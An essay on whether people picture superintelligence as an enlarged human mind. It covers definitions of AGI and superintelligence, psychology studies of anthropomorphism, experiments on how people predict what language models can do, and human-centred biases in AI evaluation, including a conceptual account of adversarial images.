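# Human-centred expectations about superior intelligence, and whether human-like general intelligence must come first

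## What do human-like, general and superhuman intelligence mean?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect far more capable than any human being. With none to study, people have to reason about it from examples they already know. One possible model is a chess engine such as Stockfish, which beats every human player but can do nothing else. Another is an ordinary person, who plays chess badly but can cook, read a bus timetable, follow a quarrel between neighbours and do thousands of other things moderately well. Much of the writing on advanced AI starts from the person, and it often assumes that a superior mind would be an enlarged human mind and that machines must reach human-like general intelligence before they can surpass us. Both assumptions are hard to assess as they stand, because "human-like", "general" and "superhuman" each have more than one meaning in this literature, and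 a claim that is plausible on one meaning can be false on another.

### Intelligence and its breadth

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. This leaves out much that people associate with minds, including consciousness. Even a thermostat has a little intelligence in this sense, since it uses a temperature reading to keep a room warm, but it lacks breadth. A system has more general intelligence when it can achieve more kinds of goals in more kinds of environments. No finite system could achieve every goal in every environment, so general intelligence is a matter of degree.

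Narrow AI sits near the bottom of that range. The term covers systems that are competent in one task or a small family of tasks, whatever their level of skill. The best chess program plays better than anyone alive, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that it could not find its way to city hall. They also note that a self-driving car could not make a legal chess move even with a board in plain view of its camera.

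Breadth and performance therefore need separate scales. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one for each in *Levels of AGI* (2023). As *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes the performance scale, a system is "competent" at a task if it outperforms more than half of people, "expert" above 90 per cent, "virtuoso" above 99 per cent and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. On this scale AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is superhuman at Go but not even competent at anything else. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a version of the *Levels of AGI* table that lists Stockfish as superhuman narrow AI.

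The scale for breadth is cruder, with only two values, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to this in 2025 and proposed five levels based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. Their top level covers the entire suite of human cognitive tasks, so human abilities still define the upper end of the scale.

A definition can do without people altogether. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to score an agent by its performance over every computable task, with more weight on the simpler ones:

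Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ runs over the tasks, V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit of description halves a task's weight. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no procedure finds K in general. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, uses the score only to give some basis to informal definitions, which again rely on comparison with people.

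### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks, but there is little agreement beyond that. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) surveyed the definitions and found that they differ as much over what is worth building as over technical matters. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which makes paid work the test. Genewein and colleagues define it as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They add that current models already exceed humans in many respects but are not general enough, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks. Such a system would probably not be "strict AGI", the philosopher Susan Schneider's term for AI that behaves indistinguishably from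 a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks, because it would be noticeably too good at some of them.

Many writers use "AGI" and "human-level AI" interchangeably, which *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) calls unjustified. Ben Goertzel, who helped bring the term AGI into use, made a similar complaint, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss. He describes AGI as an abstract notion with no intrinsic tie to human characteristics, and says researchers aim at the human level mostly because it is a concrete target they can test for.

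The idea of a machine well beyond that level goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than we can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The usual definition today, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014): an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

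Without the phrase about domains, a pocket calculator would qualify, because computers have long outdone us in narrow domains from arithmetic to chess, as Wilks (2019) observed in a lecture at Gresham College.

Definitions of superintelligence also differ over which humans a machine must outperform. Good chose the cleverest individual. Genewein and colleagues use a much higher standard, under which a superintelligence must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. It must also do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

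Definitions also differ on what counts as one intellect. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) allowed an ensemble of networked computers to qualify but excluded companies and the scientific community. He argued that such groups can do things no individual can, but that they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Genewein and colleagues decline to draw a precise line between individuals and collectives, and allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working in parallel.

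### How good, and in what way

"Human-level" describes how well a system performs, while "human-like" describes the way it performs, and a system can be one without being the other. Suppose that only two tasks count, and that a person scores 50 out of 100 on each. A machine that scores 90 on one and 10 on the other has the same average, so it is human-level overall. But its ability profile, the pattern of its strengths and weaknesses across tasks, is very different from the person's.

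The judgement of the machine's level also depends on how the tasks are weighted. If its better task gets 70 per cent of the weight, its total rises to 66; if that task gets 30 per cent, its total falls to 34. The person's total stays at 50 in both cases. Agreeing on weights would be harder for real tasks, which are innumerable. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any single figure for general intelligence would be arbitrary, because another measure, about as plausible, would give a very different result.

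Human-like minds can differ widely in ability. A small child has a thoroughly human mind but performs far below adult level on most tests. A faithful simulation of a human brain, run a thousand times faster than the original, would be human-like and, at least in speed, superhuman.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish two ways an intelligence can be like ours. It is outwardly familiar if it acts like us in tasks that call for intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same cognitive mechanisms. Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, examines only outward familiarity. The two do not always go together, even in people. A human brain does not guarantee a typical human ability profile, since some people can name the weekday of any date across centuries but struggle with much that others find easy.

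### Model, yardstick and route

The human case can shape expectations about machines in three ways, the first of which is as the model for what a mind is. I. J. Good thought designers would have to understand more about the human brain or human thought before they could build an ultraintelligent machine, and he guessed that man would probably build it "in his own image". He limited this guess to the first such machine. He expected machines to design all the later ones, and he declined to say on what principles.

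People can also be the standard for measuring how capable a mind is. I. J. Good used them that way, and so did Bostrom in 1998. Bostrom's superintelligence had to be much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, but he did not require it to be human-like. It could be a digital computer or a culture of cortical tissue, and it might or might not be conscious.

Finally, human intelligence can be an assumed stage that machines must pass through on the way to superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this the linear model, in which AI advances from narrow systems to human-level AGI and then to superintelligence. They find it in Bostrom's 2014 book, where a machine first matches the human baseline, later matches the combined intellect of humanity, and then keeps improving.

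None of these roles implies the others. Researchers can compare a machine's intelligence with a human's without assuming that the machine thinks like a human, or that it must reach human-like general intelligence before surpassing humans.

Measuring intelligence against humans can be reasonable, but it becomes anthropocentric bias when someone treats human abilities, methods or motives as the standard for all intelligence without a reason. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) accept that the study of language models presumably has to begin with comparisons to humans, but they object to turning that initial template into a necessary condition.

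Anthropomorphism differs from anthropocentric bias. It means attributing human traits to something that is not human. The attribution may be mistaken or correct, and Millière and Rathkopf call it anthropomorphic *bias* only when it is unjustified. A spectator who thinks that Stockfish is angry about losing its queen wrongly anthropomorphises it. A second spectator, who says that Stockfish spotted a threat to its king, also describes it in human terms, but the description is fair if it means only that the program detected the threat and answered it. A third, who insists that Stockfish cannot really play chess because it has no feel for the game, shows anthropocentric bias by treating a human method as a requirement for competence.

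The primatologist Frans de Waal coined "anthropodenial" for the refusal to see human-like traits in other animals. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) groups it with anthropocentric bias, as the opposite of attributing human tendencies to a model too readily. The same person can make both of these opposite errors. Someone might expect any dangerous AI to want power as a tyrant does, and so see no danger in a system that shows no desire for power.

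### Four readings of the necessity claim

The necessity claim is the assumption that human-like general intelligence must exist before superhuman capability can. If superhuman capability requires surpassing people at only one narrow task, Stockfish is already a counterexample. If it requires surpassing them in virtually all domains, the claim is partly true by definition, because any such system must be general. The cases worth arguing about lie in between, where a machine surpasses people in one or several large, open-ended fields, such as scientific research. In these cases, the claim can be read in four ways.

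1. *Mechanism.* Superhuman AI must first work by human-like mechanisms. A system that outdid the best physicists by methods with no counterpart in human thought would refute this.
2. *Ability profile.* Superhuman AI must first have a human-like pattern of strengths and weaknesses. This would fall if an AI surpassed human researchers across the sciences and still could not reliably count the people in a photograph. Schneider's name for AI with such an uneven profile is a "savant system".
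3. *Single system.* Superhuman AI must first be one system of broad competence. The counterexample would be a set of separate programs, each confined to its own speciality, that together did better research than any human institution; Eric Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services describes an arrangement of this general kind.
4. *Collection.* Superhuman AI must first belong to a collection that is broad as a whole. To refute this, a handful of specialised programs would have to surpass every human team in a major field, say the design of new medicines, while the whole set remained useless for law, teaching or small talk.

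The mechanism reading requires deciding how closely to compare humans and machines. If being made of neurons counts as part of a mechanism, silicon computers are ruled out by definition. Millière and Rathkopf recommend comparing algorithms and setting the physical material aside. But if any use of information to reach a goal counts as human-like, the criterion is too loose, because even a thermostat meets it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raise a related worry about definitions of AGI. They argue that whether human-like results require human-like processes is an empirical question, which should not be settled by definition.

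A forecast that human-like AGI will come first is also weaker than the claim that it must. If human-like AGI appeared before anything superhuman in the relevant sense, that would show that the human route works, but not whether another route would have worked too. If something superhuman in that sense came first, that single case would refute the corresponding reading of the necessity claim.

The readings can have different answers, but three of them are linked. A human-like ability profile is broad, so if superhuman AI needed one, it would also need a single broad system, which counts as a broad collection with one member. Refuting the collection reading would therefore also refute the single-system and profile readings. But a broad AI with very uneven abilities could be a counterexample to the profile reading without being one to the other two. The mechanism reading is independent of all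 three, because a program might closely copy the workings of the human visual system and only sort photographs.

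## Do people picture superior minds as enlarged human minds?

Psychologists have no superintelligence to compare with people's picture of one, but they have studied how people think about God, whom many believers describe as a mind without limits.

### God and an imaginary supercomputer

Barrett and Keil (1996), in *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, compared what university students said about God with what they assumed while following a story. On a questionnaire, 17 of 18 students agreed that God knows everything, can read minds and can do several mental activities at once. The wider sample included atheists and agnostics, who answered as if God exists.

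The students also heard eight stories of about 100 words each. In one, a boy gets his leg stuck between two rocks in a river and starts to pray while God is answering another prayer elsewhere in the world. Soon God pushes one of the rocks and frees him. The students then had about two seconds to decide whether the story had included a given piece of information, for example that God had just finished answering the other prayer when God helped the boy. The story did not include this, and a God who can do many things at once would not need to finish first. On 22 such items, which gave God human limits, the students were right 38.8 per cent of the time, compared with 86.2 per cent for ordinary facts in the stories. Guessing would have produced about 50 per cent.

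Poor memory does not explain the errors, because students who could look at the printed stories still made many of them. Barrett and Keil also asked 13 students to retell four of the stories, and 12 of them added human limits that the originals lacked. In one story God is listening to two birds near an airport when a loud jet lands, and several students wrote that God could no longer hear the birds. Another student compared God to Santa Claus, who reaches every house in a single night. The God in this comparison is close to an enlarged human being, because he takes prayers one at a time but gets through them all.

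In one control condition, Barrett and Keil told 15 students about "Uncomp", an imaginary supercomputer of the year 4093 that the United Nations had built to keep the peace. It consists of tiny discs that cover every square centimetre of the Earth, sense everything (including the electrical activity of brains) and act on objects at a distance. Uncomp has no central processor, never moves and does many things in many places at once. A quiz confirmed that the students understood this, with only one mistake in the whole group. They then heard the same stories with Uncomp in God's place. Their accuracy was 49.1 per cent on the critical items, against 81.5 per cent on ordinary facts, and some recalled that Uncomp had moved.

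The students gave human limits to Uncomp less often than to God, so the wording of the stories cannot explain the whole effect. But they still often gave Uncomp human limits, even though they had just described its abilities correctly. Confusion may be part of the reason, since they did so about as often as they would have by guessing. Barrett and Keil thought the idea of Uncomp was probably too new and complicated for most students to apply while following a story.

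In a further set of conditions, students read the stories at their own pace, and the results show that people can avoid the errors. The table gives accuracy on the critical items as a percentage of accuracy on ordinary facts, so 100 would mean the students made no extra errors about the character's limits.

| Character in the stories | Format | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| God | heard | 45.1% |
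| Uncomp | heard | 59.9% |
| Superman | read | 46.1% |
| God | read | 62.2% |
| God, with an instruction to think of him as "radically different from a human" | read | 55.9% |
| God, after students rated a list of his properties | read | 76.6% |
| Mog, Beebo and Swek, invented beings with a written description of each | read | 92.5% |

Mog, Beebo and Swek were fictional beings from another dimension with many of the powers that people attribute to God. Students could look up those powers at any time, and the errors almost disappeared. The general instruction that God is nothing like a human had no detectable benefit. If the same holds for AI, people may benefit much more from a list of what a system can and cannot do, with time to consult it, than from a warning that it "does not think like us".

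It is less certain that the students had specifically *human* limits in mind. Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in god concepts*, points out that several of the limits, such as moving about or being in a particular place, belong to physical objects and living things in general. Others, such as having a single focus of attention, would apply to any creature with a mind. A dog has all of these limits too. The experiments therefore support the somewhat weaker conclusion that people understand a superior mind as a familiar kind of agent, of which humans are the most obvious example.

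Barrett and Keil also acknowledged that their sample was small and religiously mixed, and that every story presupposed a God who acts in the world. Later work also suggests that people are selective about which human properties they attribute to God. In the first of three studies in *Attributes of God* (2016), participants attributed human psychological properties to God more often than bodily ones. Barrett and Richert's *Anthropomorphism or preparedness?* (2003) suggested that recent research might support an alternative to the traditional account that children first think of God as a big superhuman who lives in the sky.

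### Animals from other planets

Religious teaching may partly explain why people imagine human-like gods, since scripture often describes God in human terms. People have no such teaching about what animals on a distant planet look like. In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward asked people to invent some, and their creatures usually had features common in animals on Earth, including eyes, legs and a left side that mirrored the right, even when he asked participants to use their wildest imagination. Ward called this "structured imagination", meaning that people create a new member of a category by adapting members they already know.

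His group later asked 71 students to draw such an animal and report what had influenced them. Forty-five named at least one specific animal from Earth. The animals they used tended to be the ones that came to mind most readily when other students listed animals. In another of the group's experiments, students drew extraterrestrials with a specified attribute. They made the creatures more human in form when the attribute was one that people regard as central to being human, such as intelligence or emotional complexity.

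*The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* identifies a weakness in these experiments. The instructions themselves prompt people to think of familiar examples, so a request for an "animal" invites participants to think of a dog. The word "superintelligence" could have a similar effect outside the laboratory, since the intelligence most people know best is human.

### The three-factor theory

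People anthropomorphize only some unfamiliar things, and how much they do so varies greatly between people and situations. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed a three-factor theory in 2007 to explain this variation.

1. *Available knowledge of humans.* People know far more about being human than about being anything else, so this knowledge is the easiest basis for guesses about an unknown agent. Human cues make them more likely to use it. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an account of Epley's research for general readers, gives eyes and a voice as examples.
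2. *The wish to predict.* People want to understand and control what is around them, and treating something as a person gives them a way to anticipate it. The technical term for this wish is "effectance motivation", which *Making meaning by seeing human* traces to work by the psychologist White in 1959.
3. *The wish for company.* People who lack social connection are more likely to find it in things that are not human.

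The second factor has experimental support. In five studies, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) found that people anthropomorphised a nonhuman agent more when it seemed unpredictable or when they had more incentive to master it. On the third factor, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) deals directly with AI, but it examines how the system is presented rather than how lonely the user is.

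The theory implies that people should anthropomorphize an unfamiliar AI most when it talks like a person, behaves unexpectedly and keeps a lonely user company. They should anthropomorphize a program that predicts protein shapes much less, even if it far exceeds human ability. Fluent language probably matters most. *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that people who see a machine perform tasks of logic and language tend to assume it has many other mental faculties.

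The wish for company is unlikely to matter much with a hypothetical superintelligence, because nobody can talk to one yet. But people who expect one have strong reasons to want to predict it and no examples to learn from. Both should push them towards using the human mind as a model for it.

### Human difficulty and machine difficulty

Researchers can compare people's expectations of existing AI systems with how those systems perform. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people expect machines to struggle with the same problems as humans. They took 414 questions from an international school mathematics test and measured the difficulty of each by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, answered 82 per cent correctly, compared with 67 per cent for the average person. Its chance of answering correctly was unrelated to how hard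 people found the question.

Dreyfuss and Raux then rewarded participants for accurate predictions. One group of 222 predicted the answers of a randomly chosen person, and a second group of 911 predicted ChatGPT's. Both groups expected fewer successes on questions that people find hard. The slope of predicted success against difficulty for people was −0.65 for the person and −0.32 for ChatGPT. The correct slope for ChatGPT would have been about zero. Participants therefore distinguished ChatGPT from a person, but still expected its success to fall about half as steeply as a person's on questions that people find harder.

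The participants also learned from ChatGPT's successes and failures as if it were a human pupil. They lowered their expectations more after it failed a question that people find easy, and raised them more after it succeeded on a hard one. This reasoning works well for pupils. Suppose a strong pupil fails an easy sum 1 per cent of the time and a hard one 40 per cent of the time, while a weak pupil fails them 20 and 80 per cent of the time. A teacher who initially thinks both kinds of pupil equally likely should put the chance that hers is weak at 67 per cent after a failure on the hard sum, and at 95 per cent after a failure on the easy one. But if a machine's errors are unrelated to what people find difficult, both failures are equally informative about its ability.

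Practice did not fully correct the mistake. In another experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a question to a human or to the AI, and they learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. The human answered 78 per cent of easy questions and 23 per cent of hard ones correctly, while the AI answered 66 per cent of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard questions. Of the 59 participants who saw an AI with a name and a typewriter effect, 34 per cent ended up giving it both kinds of question. Of the 58 who saw the same system presented as a neutral "black box", only 15 per cent did. In the first group 55 per cent chose the best policy, compared with 73 per cent in the second. The human-like presentation therefore contributed to the error, as one would expect from the first factor in Epley and colleagues' theory.

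In a related field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents some real mistakes made by a parenting chatbot called Dewey. All the answers were equally useless, but some were mistakes that a reasonable person might make and others were not. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is an understandable misreading, while advice on baby food is bizarre. The bizarre errors reduced trust 75 per cent more than the understandable ones. Of the parents who had seen the bizarre errors, 39 per cent then chose a link to the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent of those who had seen the understandable ones. An absurd misunderstanding would be good evidence that a human adviser was incompetent, but Dewey's answers were mostly very useful.

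### From one answer to another

People generalise partly by difficulty, but they also have to decide which topics go together. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such judgements. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects as varied as law, mathematics and moral philosophy.

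For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The changes they did make followed a pattern that a fairly small language model could learn to predict. For instance, a wrong answer about chemistry was likely to lower expectations about metabolism, but a right answer about a sitcom had little effect on expectations about arithmetic.

Vafa and colleagues then used this pattern to estimate what people would believe about eight real models, and compared the estimates with the models' actual answers. Llama-2 70B, an open model of the time, could work out an economic quantity and then fail at basic arithmetic. GPT-4 matched expectations best when users needed only 50 per cent confidence to rely on a model. When they needed 99 per cent, it matched them worst, because its successes encouraged too much confidence in its answers to other questions. The differences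 at 99 per cent were small, however, with all eight models scoring between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The study does not directly show that people use a human model, because Vafa and colleagues did not ask participants to make the same judgements about a person. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that the results reflect beliefs about human abilities, since people see ability in mathematics as more closely related to ability in physics than to ability in literature. This is plausible, but someone who knew nothing about human abilities could still guess that chemistry and metabolism are related.

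*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports broader generalisation. Its participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Vafa and colleagues that most pairs of questions produce no change, though the choice of tasks may explain the difference. In both studies, people had trouble anticipating uneven abilities.

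*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user in a series of decision problems. The study scored each set of predictions from 0, if it matched the average human choice, to 1, if it matched GPT-4o's. On average, the predictions were substantially closer to the human choice. This is perhaps the clearest demonstration that people use humans as a model for AI, because it compares their predictions with both human and GPT-4o choices. However, it covers only particular decision problems, and its participants had far more experience of people than of GPT-4o.

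### Bias or reasonable guess

There is good reason to think that findings about God are relevant to AI. Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo (2010), in *Social Cognition Unbound*, treat the humanising of gods, computers and genes as a single tendency, and the Uncomp condition produced a weaker version of the God result with a machine. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) links the two more directly. In that study, 238 people judged invented predictions about their own behaviour, and those who found the predictions credible when they came from an "AI" also tended to believe in astrology and the paranormal. But this is only a correlation, and it concerns trust in a source more than how people picture a mind.

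People also think of machines as lacking things that humans have. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), 286 participants thought it rather unlikely that a computer could ever become conscious or surpass a human in moral intelligence, with average ratings of 2.28 and 2.62 on a scale with a midpoint of 3. Participants in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) judged AI advisers more rational than human ones, although the two recommended almost identical donations, £36.70 and £35.90 on average. This could reflect a stereotype that machines are logical, or the models may have argued better. Either way, these results suggest that people picture AI as a human mind with some parts enlarged and others missing.

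Dreyfuss and Raux argue that projection can result from limited information and is not simply a bias. This seems right for a first guess. Someone who knows only that a system answers questions in good English will base the guess on humans, because nothing else does that. Language models also learn from human writing, so the guess will often be correct. Projection becomes anthropocentric bias when people keep expecting the human pattern without a reason, as some of Dreyfuss and Raux's participants did after 60 rounds of feedback.

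The effect of expertise is harder to establish. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) maintains that AI experts as well as laypeople face pressure to anthropomorphise, but does not measure this. Vafa and colleagues analysed their respondents as one group and left differences between people to future research. Ward found structured imagination even in science fiction authors, who imagine such creatures for a living, so practice is probably not enough to prevent it.

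Barrett and Keil's results suggest that detailed knowledge of the particular mind would help more, if people have time to use it. AI researchers have some such knowledge of current systems, and it may well protect them from the cruder mistakes. They know much less about a superintelligence that does not exist, so when they think about one they may rely on the human example nearly as much as everyone else.

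## How does comparison with humans distort judgements of what machines can do?

Researchers who compare AI systems with people can underestimate or overestimate what the systems can do. A model may fail a test for a reason that has little to do with the ability being tested, or pass it without having that ability. Millière and Rathkopf discuss these mistakes using a distinction from linguistics. *Performance* is how well a system does on a task, and *competence* is its capacity to do well under ideal conditions. A student who cheats in an exam performs well without competence, while a nervous student may be competent but perform badly.

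Psychologists who study people recognise that someone can succeed at a task without having the ability being tested, or fail despite having it. According to Millière and Rathkopf, researchers who study language models readily doubt a model's successes but tend to take its failures at face value. They suspect that this comes from a reasonable wish to avoid anthropomorphism, but they think researchers should not try to correct one bias with another.

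### Failures with incidental causes

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows a missing competence. One of their examples is a dispute about grammar. An English verb has to agree with its subject even when other nouns come between them, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on difficult sentences of this kind, with nested clauses, and the people did better.

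Lampinen pointed out a year later that the two groups had been tested under different conditions. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given no examples. When Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tried on humans. The examples may have taught the models the skill instead of revealing it, but the same objection applies to the people, who had also practised.

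The way a question is asked can also hide an ability. Hu and Frank (2024) tested models on pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The models often did worse when asked which sentence was better than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to each sentence. Similarly, many native speakers use the right verb but can't answer questions about grammar.

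In other cases the model is given too little computation. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a language model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. In one problem, somebody making lamps from glow sticks needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured the wrong answer, "jars", but after more it favoured the correct one, "glow sticks". Anyone who had stopped it early would have concluded that it could not solve the problem.

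A network can even have a working method and still perform poorly. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments on a simple kind of arithmetic in which a network had formed a general procedure, but answers it had memorised earlier kept interfering. Its results on new problems improved fully only after further training removed the memorised answers.

Explanations like these could become an excuse for any failure. A dispute about analogies shows the difficulty. In one kind of puzzle, ABC changes to ABE, so MNO should change to MNQ, because the last letter moves two places forward. Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that language models could match or beat the average person on such puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then used a shuffled alphabet, and the models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues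 replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in a list, which the models did badly unless they could use a computer program.

People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet as often as they like. Letting the model use a program to count would help show whether counting is incidental here. The errors should mostly disappear if counting is the only obstacle, and Lewis and Mitchell's conclusion would be much stronger if the errors remained. Millière and Rathkopf also recommend examining the model's internal workings, which is the most direct way to find out whether something incidental caused a failure.

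### An inflated human standard

People easily overlook unequal tests if they assume that humans would do well under almost any conditions. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, the philosopher Buckner (2021) attributes this to "anthropofabulation", a bias that combines a human-centred definition of an ability with an exaggerated view of how well humans exercise it. He thinks people exaggerate because introspection and cultural tradition lead them to see human thought as rational and largely independent of its surroundings. Comparative psychologists have made this mistake when comparing apes with children. In some studies, the children sat on a familiar caregiver's lap, while the chimpanzees faced a stranger behind Plexiglas.

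Buckner finds the same bias in the complaint that neural networks need far more examples than people do. ImageNet, a standard training set, has 14 million labelled images, whereas an infant seems to learn what a new toy looks like from playing with it once. But human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, so ten minutes with the toy provide 6,000 to 7,200 views of it. The brain also replays experiences during sleep and daydreaming. Buckner suggests that, with these replays included, the ten minutes might fairly count as tens of thousands of examples.

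Some gaps remain even after this correction. AlphaGo played over 100 million games against versions of itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol cannot have played more than 50,000 in his life. Lee would have had to replay each game 2,000 times in his head to reach the same total. Buckner shows that critics have often counted human experience wrongly, but people may still learn more from each example than machines do.

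He makes a similar reply to the complaint that neural networks are black boxes. Engineers can generate the picture that most strongly activates a given unit in a network, and it is often a bizarre mixture, such as a "pig-snail". These mixtures are not evidence of an alien mind, because the same technique produces similar ones for single neurons in a live monkey. People cannot report what their individual neurons respond to, so it is unfair to compare a network's units with the categories people notice in themselves.

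Critics can also keep machines from meeting the human standard by redefining it. Buckner discusses the claim that neural networks cannot do "real" learning because they cannot demonstrate what they have learned from formal definitions, as a mathematics student can. By that test, children do not really learn to walk or talk. The word "real" has no agreed empirical meaning here, so critics can make the requirement stricter whenever a machine meets it.

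### Success on tests and in conversation

A machine's success on human tests can also mislead. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this establishes human-level general intelligence. If we can infer anything about a person's other abilities from their score, it is because skill at these puzzles goes with some of those abilities in humans. A machine with a different structure may have this skill without those other abilities.

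Fluent language creates the same difficulty, and probably a greater temptation to infer other abilities from one. Somebody who clearly explains how to treat a burn can usually answer a follow-up question and recognise bad advice. A language model may be able to do these things too, but its explanation is weaker evidence that it can, because it has learned from a great many explanations written by people. The other abilities need to be tested separately.

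When people infer broad understanding from a machine's high score, or general incompetence from a single strange mistake, they assume that the machine's abilities are connected in the way human abilities are.

Millière and Rathkopf judge competence by whether a method works on new cases. In their example, a program that looks up every answer in a giant table would get the sums in the table right but fail on all others, so it would not be competent at addition. A network that had learned a general procedure would be competent, even if no human adds that way. Their term "mechanistic chauvinism" describes the tendency to treat any substantial difference from the human method as a sign that the machine's method lacks generality.

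### Adversarial images

Image classifiers are a harder case, because they handle huge numbers of new photographs well but make errors that seem absurd. An adversarial image is one altered to cause such an error. In a well-known example, a classifier correctly identified a photograph of a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence, but identified it as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence after a change too small for people to see.

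Goodfellow and colleagues, who published the panda example, concluded that classifiers do not learn the true concepts behind the labels. They compared the classifiers to "a Potemkin village that works well on naturally occurring data". The psychologist Gary Marcus has also cited adversarial images as evidence that deep learning is superficial. According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, the usual inference is that, because people label the altered picture easily, a classifier that fails must be applying statistical rules by rote, without understanding what a panda is.

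Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed a different explanation. They treat a feature as any number that one can compute from an image, for example a measure of how furry it looks. Suppose there are only two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that for some positive number ρ the average over images satisfies

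E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ.

A useful feature is also robust if the agreement survives the most harmful small change δ that an attacker could make to each image. For some positive γ,

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A feature that measures the shape of the ears might have an average agreement of 0.9, and one that measures a pattern in the pixels too faint for people to see might have an average agreement of 0.3. If a tiny change can shift the ear measure by only 0.1, its agreement stays at 0.8 or more. If the same change can shift the pattern measure by 0.5, its agreement can fall to −0.2, and it then tends to indicate the wrong class. Both features help with ordinary photographs, so a classifier trained only for accuracy will use both.

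Ilyas and colleagues tested this with a training set that would look completely mislabelled to a person. They altered a picture of a dog, for example, imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier identified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did the same with the rest of the collection. A new classifier trained on these images was fairly accurate on ordinary, unaltered photographs with the correct labels. The visible content of the training images could not have taught it which label was right, so it must have learned something about real cats from the invisible changes.

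They also made a training set that contained mainly the features used by a robust classifier. Ordinary training on this set produced a classifier with good accuracy on both normal and adversarial images. The vulnerability therefore depends partly on which patterns the training images contain.

The explanation does not cover every adversarial image. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that some attacks do not exploit useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", or blind spots of a particular trained network. The useful features may also be less alien than they appear. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some are entangled with robust features that people recognise, even though the small patterns look meaningless on their own.

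Human perception may have more in common with the classifiers than the panda example suggests. Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people "rubbish images", which seem meaningless but are confidently labelled by classifiers. When people had to choose from a list of labels, they guessed the machine's choice with high accuracy. The machines had also been forced to choose a label, whereas a person can normally say that a picture shows nothing in particular. Buckner compares this to an inkblot that looks like a duck without anyone thinking it is a picture of one.

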